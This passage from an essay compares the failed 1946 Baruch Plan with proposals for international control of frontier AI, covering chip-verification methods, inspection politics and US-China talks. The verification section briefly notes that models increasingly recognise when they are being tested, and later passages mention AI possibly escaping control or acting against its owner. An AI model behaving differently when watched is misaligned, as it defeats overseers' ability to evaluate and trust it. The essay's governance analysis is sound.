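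Licensing would be much cheaper than buying the companies, and Baruch's version of the plan already left room for it. But it would give up the main advantage of ownership. The consultants pointed out in their chapter on the Authority's functions that a banned activity is far easier to spot than abuse of a lawful one, and inspectors in a licensing system for AI would be looking for abuse.

### What an inspector would have to establish

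Mauricio Baker was fairly optimistic about checking AI work in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation would be substantial. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and at least a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly when there was political will.

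An inspector would have to establish where the chips are, what they are running and what the resulting model can do.

Sales records provide a first count of the chips, and satellites can find large data centres from their buildings and power supply. The best method for locating an individual chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The method is therefore close to practical use for new chips whose owners cooperate. But a disconnected chip does not reply, and an inspector who gets no reply cannot tell whether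 the chip was smuggled or the machine is just broken. A government that makes its own chips can also leave out the key.

Finding out what the chips are running is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and that the developer keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the recorded training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. They could do this for a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of a site's chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, they miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the run uses 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 catches it about 95% of the time, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. The formula assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs and that inspectors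 know about all the chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Gabriel Kulp and other colleagues developed the engineering further, describing six largely independent layers of verification so that the regime could survive if one failed. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Much of this technology still had to be built or tested against serious attack. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes recent work that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this work would succeed against a hostile state. A developer could also divide a large run among several companies or countries so that each part stayed below the limit. Inspectors would then need to combine records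 from all of them.

For the third task, the best method is to test the model directly. Evaluators give it hacking or biology problems, along with tools and extra training, and see how far it gets. This is the most mature of the three methods, since companies and government institutes already test models before release. But a model's failure on a test is poor evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt, more computing time or a little further training may bring it out. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. AI evaluators have no measurement equivalent to a nuclear inspector's weighing of plutonium to compare it with the accounts.

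Daley, an AI professor at Western University in Canada, thinks these problems make one another worse. A monitor that checks a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. The country therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because AI that finds more evidence of cheating in the same data also finds more secrets. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that inspected parties should be able to verify exactly what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley expects this to slow the cycle but not end it.

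The history of nuclear testing supports part of this argument. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate rather than a scientific result. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed inspectors. Scientists from different countries later spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley recommends joint trials for AI on a much shorter timescale.

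Daley's example, an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, is also an easier case than a Baruch Plan for AI. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent either country from surprising the other, and it could still work if some violations were missed. A permanent ban could not work if inspectors missed many violations, especially if they discovered a forbidden model only after its developer had trained and copied it.

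International ownership would solve some of this. If the authority ran the frontier laboratories, its own staff would see the largest declared runs, which is how the consultants of 1946 hoped to avoid elaborate inspections. But chips owned by others would remain a problem. The consultants could treat any national uranium mine as a "red light" because uranium then had few other uses, whereas a cluster that runs AI models for millions of customers can also train new ones. The authority would therefore still have to inspect clusters it didn't own or, if it treated every large cluster as a red light, take over much of the AI industry.

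## Whether rival governments would accept outside control

An authority that inspects data centres or takes over AI companies needs the consent of the governments that host them. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to consent to the Baruch Plan, which would have removed its veto over punishments, brought foreign inspectors onto its territory, and let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the least important of these three issues.

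### The veto

The United States had itself insisted on a veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, because it would not let an international body send American forces into action without American consent. Baruch wanted to exempt atomic energy from the veto because he feared a violator could build bombs while the Security Council argued.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that Dean Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, thought the veto mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided, and if they were unwilling to fight, winning a vote would not help them. Acheson saw the plan mainly as a way to warn of violations. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the Authority's plants would need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs, giving the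 others time to act.

They were probably right about punishment, but a veto would have protected the Soviet Union from the control body's ordinary decisions as well as from war. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control body to be American in practice. Compromise may have been possible, since in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that inspectors work under their own rules, with majority votes in some cases. But Baruch had spent months telling Americans that there must be no veto, which made it hard for him to give way while he was still the delegate.

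An AI authority could not safely vote to authorise an attack on the United States or China today, because both have nuclear weapons. Its voting rules would therefore matter mostly for routine decisions, such as who gets a licence and which sites inspectors visit.

### Wallace's two cards

The order of the stages was a more serious problem. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants left it out of their first draft because they thought writing distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics, but Acheson's committee made them add it. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime science office, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. An immediate handover would therefore have left the Soviets stronger.

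The Baruch Plan was to take effect in stages, beginning with a survey of raw materials and ending with the United States giving up its bombs, and nobody set a date for the United States to stop making new ones. *Pravda*'s first detailed attack on the plan focused on this point.

Wallace made a similar criticism in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to negotiate with, which were American ignorance of its progress in atomic science and of its uranium and thorium resources. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace objected that it was asking the Soviet Union to reveal what it had first, and would only then decide whether to continue.

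If the United States had withdrawn after the survey, it would also have known which mines to attack, and the Soviet Union could not have taken the information back. Gromyko's counterproposal put disarmament first, which shifted the risk to the United States, because the Soviet Union could have refused inspections after the Americans had disarmed.

The Commerce Department published Wallace's letter in September because it seemed likely to leak, according to *Wallace Again*, a press report of the time. Wallace accepted that the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it had caught up, but wanted to negotiate anyway. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation two days after publication. Baruch then called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace answered that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the deadlock, according to the notes to *Telephone Message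 from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace had described the stages accurately, but he had no easy alternative to offer, because countries cannot start with an equal exchange when one of them has all the bombs.

The United States and China could avoid some of this trap because both have large clusters and strong models. They could declare the same kind of information on the same day, and either could stop after any step without having given away much more than the other. But China would still lose more from a full count of chips. The American government would learn how many chips China had smuggled and how well Huawei's production was going, and therefore where its export controls were failing. China would learn the size of American clusters, which American companies often announce anyway.

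### Inspectors on Soviet soil

Even with fairer stages, the plan would have brought foreign inspectors into a closed country. Gromyko said in July 1946 that inspection was incompatible with the sovereignty of states. The Soviet government also had practical reasons to object. The war had ruined much of the Soviet Union, and its leaders did not want the United States to see how weak it was. The United States could also have used a list of Soviet atomic sites to choose targets. This fear was reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals and newspaper columnists who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

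In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement needs enough transparency for each side to believe that the other is complying, but that the same transparency can help a rival plan an attack. If the least inspection that would reassure one government is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree on any inspection, even if both would rather avoid an arms race. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to 1946 and find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

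The Soviet position shifted late in the year. Skobel'tsyn warned on 12 October that the delegation appeared to oppose the whole idea of control. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later. The historian David Holloway cautions, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, that this does not show that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and a coherent counterproposal helped him do so. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared sites, with almost no provision for searching for secret ones.

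Inspecting data centres would in some ways reveal less about a country than the inspections needed under the Baruch Plan. To rule out a hidden uranium mine or nuclear plant in 1946, inspectors would have needed to survey the Soviet Union, a huge country whose government kept even ordinary facts about its industry secret. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, and inspectors who only counted chips at known sites would learn little that could help an attacker.

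The work done on the chips is far more sensitive. A single cluster may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and military work. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined that monitors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. This might suit governments that mainly fear each other's weapons, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from training a dangerous model.

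A limited agreement to declare and count chips might be verifiable with inspections that rival governments would accept. A permanent ban on certain training runs would require inspectors to know what the chips were doing and to search for undeclared clusters. Those searches would revive much of the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan.

### Why the talks would probably have failed anyway

The talks would probably have failed even with better stages and less argument about the veto, because neither government wanted an agreement enough. American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and many also expected it to help them in negotiations. They were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to win it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to serious concessions because they believed the United States would then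 stay ahead for decades. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. By 1947 even Oppenheimer, who had done much to design the Authority, was asking Baruch's successor to pull out of the talks.

Stalin was even less interested. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and he does not seem to have feared either the weapon or an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

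Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure overdetermined. They think clearer policymaking would not have been enough. In their view, success would have required a very different situation, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or rough parity in both nuclear and conventional power, which would have made an equal bargain easier to find. The evidence about Stalin is almost enough to support this conclusion by itself.

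### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are much closer to parity in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists what the Americans had in 1946: a monopoly of bombs, the factories to make more, and people with experience that nobody could get from books. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, although the United States has received about seven times as much new computing power as China since 2022. Near parity in models makes a bargain easier because both countries would give up something real, but the gap in computing power makes it harder because a freeze could lock in the American lead. A close race may also be more dangerous while it lasts. Hatz describes work by Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races and found particular dangers when the competitors were closely matched.

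Trade should help the United States and China accept outside control of AI. The American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other, and Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. The United States and China still buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods from each other a year. American industry needs rare earths that China refines, and Chinese AI companies want American chips. Either government could punish a violation by cutting off supplies, which is a more believable threat than war. But both governments have already restricted these supplies to put pressure on each other in other disputes, so an unrelated dispute could wreck an AI agreement.

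The Second World War made Americans and Soviets allies and made the public more willing to consider radical ideas such as an international Authority. The United States and China have no recent experience of this kind. They last fought on the same side in that war, and five years after it ended they were fighting each other in Korea. This makes agreement harder today, though perhaps not by much, because the American-Soviet alliance fell apart within about a year of the war's end.

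The lack of an event like Hiroshima probably matters more, since experts and governments still disagree about whether AI could escape human control, or how soon. Yet agreement about the bomb's power did not produce agreement about what to do. Stalin saw the destruction of Hiroshima as a reason to get a bomb quickly, and General Groves wanted the United States to have the best and biggest bombs if any were to exist. A shared fear of AI would help only if each government feared its own AI as well as its rival's. Advocates of a treaty can argue, as nobody could about the bomb in 1946, that a superintelligence might act against its owner's wishes.

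### Whether an AI lead ever stops mattering

Wallace told Truman in 1946, before any rival had the bomb, that a large lead in bombs would no longer be decisive. Once both superpowers could retaliate after an attack, limits on arsenals became easier to accept, because a government could stop building bombs without giving up its main protection. If AI's strategic value does not level off in the same way, better models might keep improving a country's weapons, economy and AI research, so the leading country would give up more each year under a cap.

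Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI's value is continuous seems to make agreement harder for the same reason, but it also implies that the parties could tolerate imperfect inspections. If AI does become useful by degrees, a model slightly over the treaty's limit gives its owner only a slight advantage, whereas one hidden bomb could have changed the balance of power in 1950. The worst case for a treaty is that AI improves gradually until some system suddenly gives its owner a decisive lead, because cheating would then be both easy to begin and extremely rewarding.

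James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give one nuclear power a decisive lead over another. To disarm a rival, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at the first attempt, without ever having tested the attack in real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI still has a deterrent, which should make it less afraid of accepting limits but also less afraid of continuing the race. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly thinks its own deterrent is about to become useless.

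Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND partly attribute the success of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to this kind of mutual vulnerability. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

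The Baruch Plan would have required the great powers to give up atomic weapons. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five countries keep theirs in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, and put most of the restrictions on everyone else. The treaty's success is encouraging for a scheme such as Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+", under which a few states would keep advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States and China would restrict themselves.

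### What the two governments have said

The American government has rejected anything like an Atomic Development Authority for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China had been more open to international cooperation in July, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Li offered it as a forum for coordinating rules and spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, but did not propose giving it power to inspect Chinese laboratories.

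The United States and China have since begun talking directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In its account, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

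US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Two years earlier, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, both governments published statements supporting a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

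These talks go further than many critics would have predicted in 2025, and an incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but they still fall far short of control by an outside body. A promise to keep humans in charge lets both governments keep their vetoes and their secrets and train whatever they like.

### Going around the veto, or giving up less

Guerreschi proposes a treaty process that no single state can veto, modeled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The Articles of Confederation could be amended only if all thirteen states agreed, but the Constitution took effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790, when it joined partly because of the threat of being treated as a foreign country in trade.

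A process like this could stop small states from holding up a treaty, but it would not get the states that matter most to join. The Baruch Plan won votes of this kind, first in the UN Atomic Energy Commission and then in the General Assembly, which endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in 1948, but the Soviet Union kept building its bomb. If either the United States or China refused to join a treaty on frontier AI, the treaty would not cover one of the two countries most able to build it, and neither is as easy to pressure as Rhode Island was. This may be why Guerreschi now spends most of his effort persuading the American and Chinese leaders to act first.

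ControlAI argues that the sovereignty states would give up is largely symbolic. This argument has some merit if the treaty prohibits only superintelligence, because no government has one, and the right to build it is worth little if nobody could control it. Governments have also accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have joined, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and a member can demand a search of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

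ControlAI's argument that the right to build superintelligence is symbolic works only for a government that already believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it would be giving up what it sees as the most powerful technology in history. Stalin did not have a bomb in 1946, just as no government has superintelligence now, but he did not regard the right to build one as symbolic. Both kinds of government would also have to accept actual inspections. Even for chemical weapons, which have far less military value, the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.
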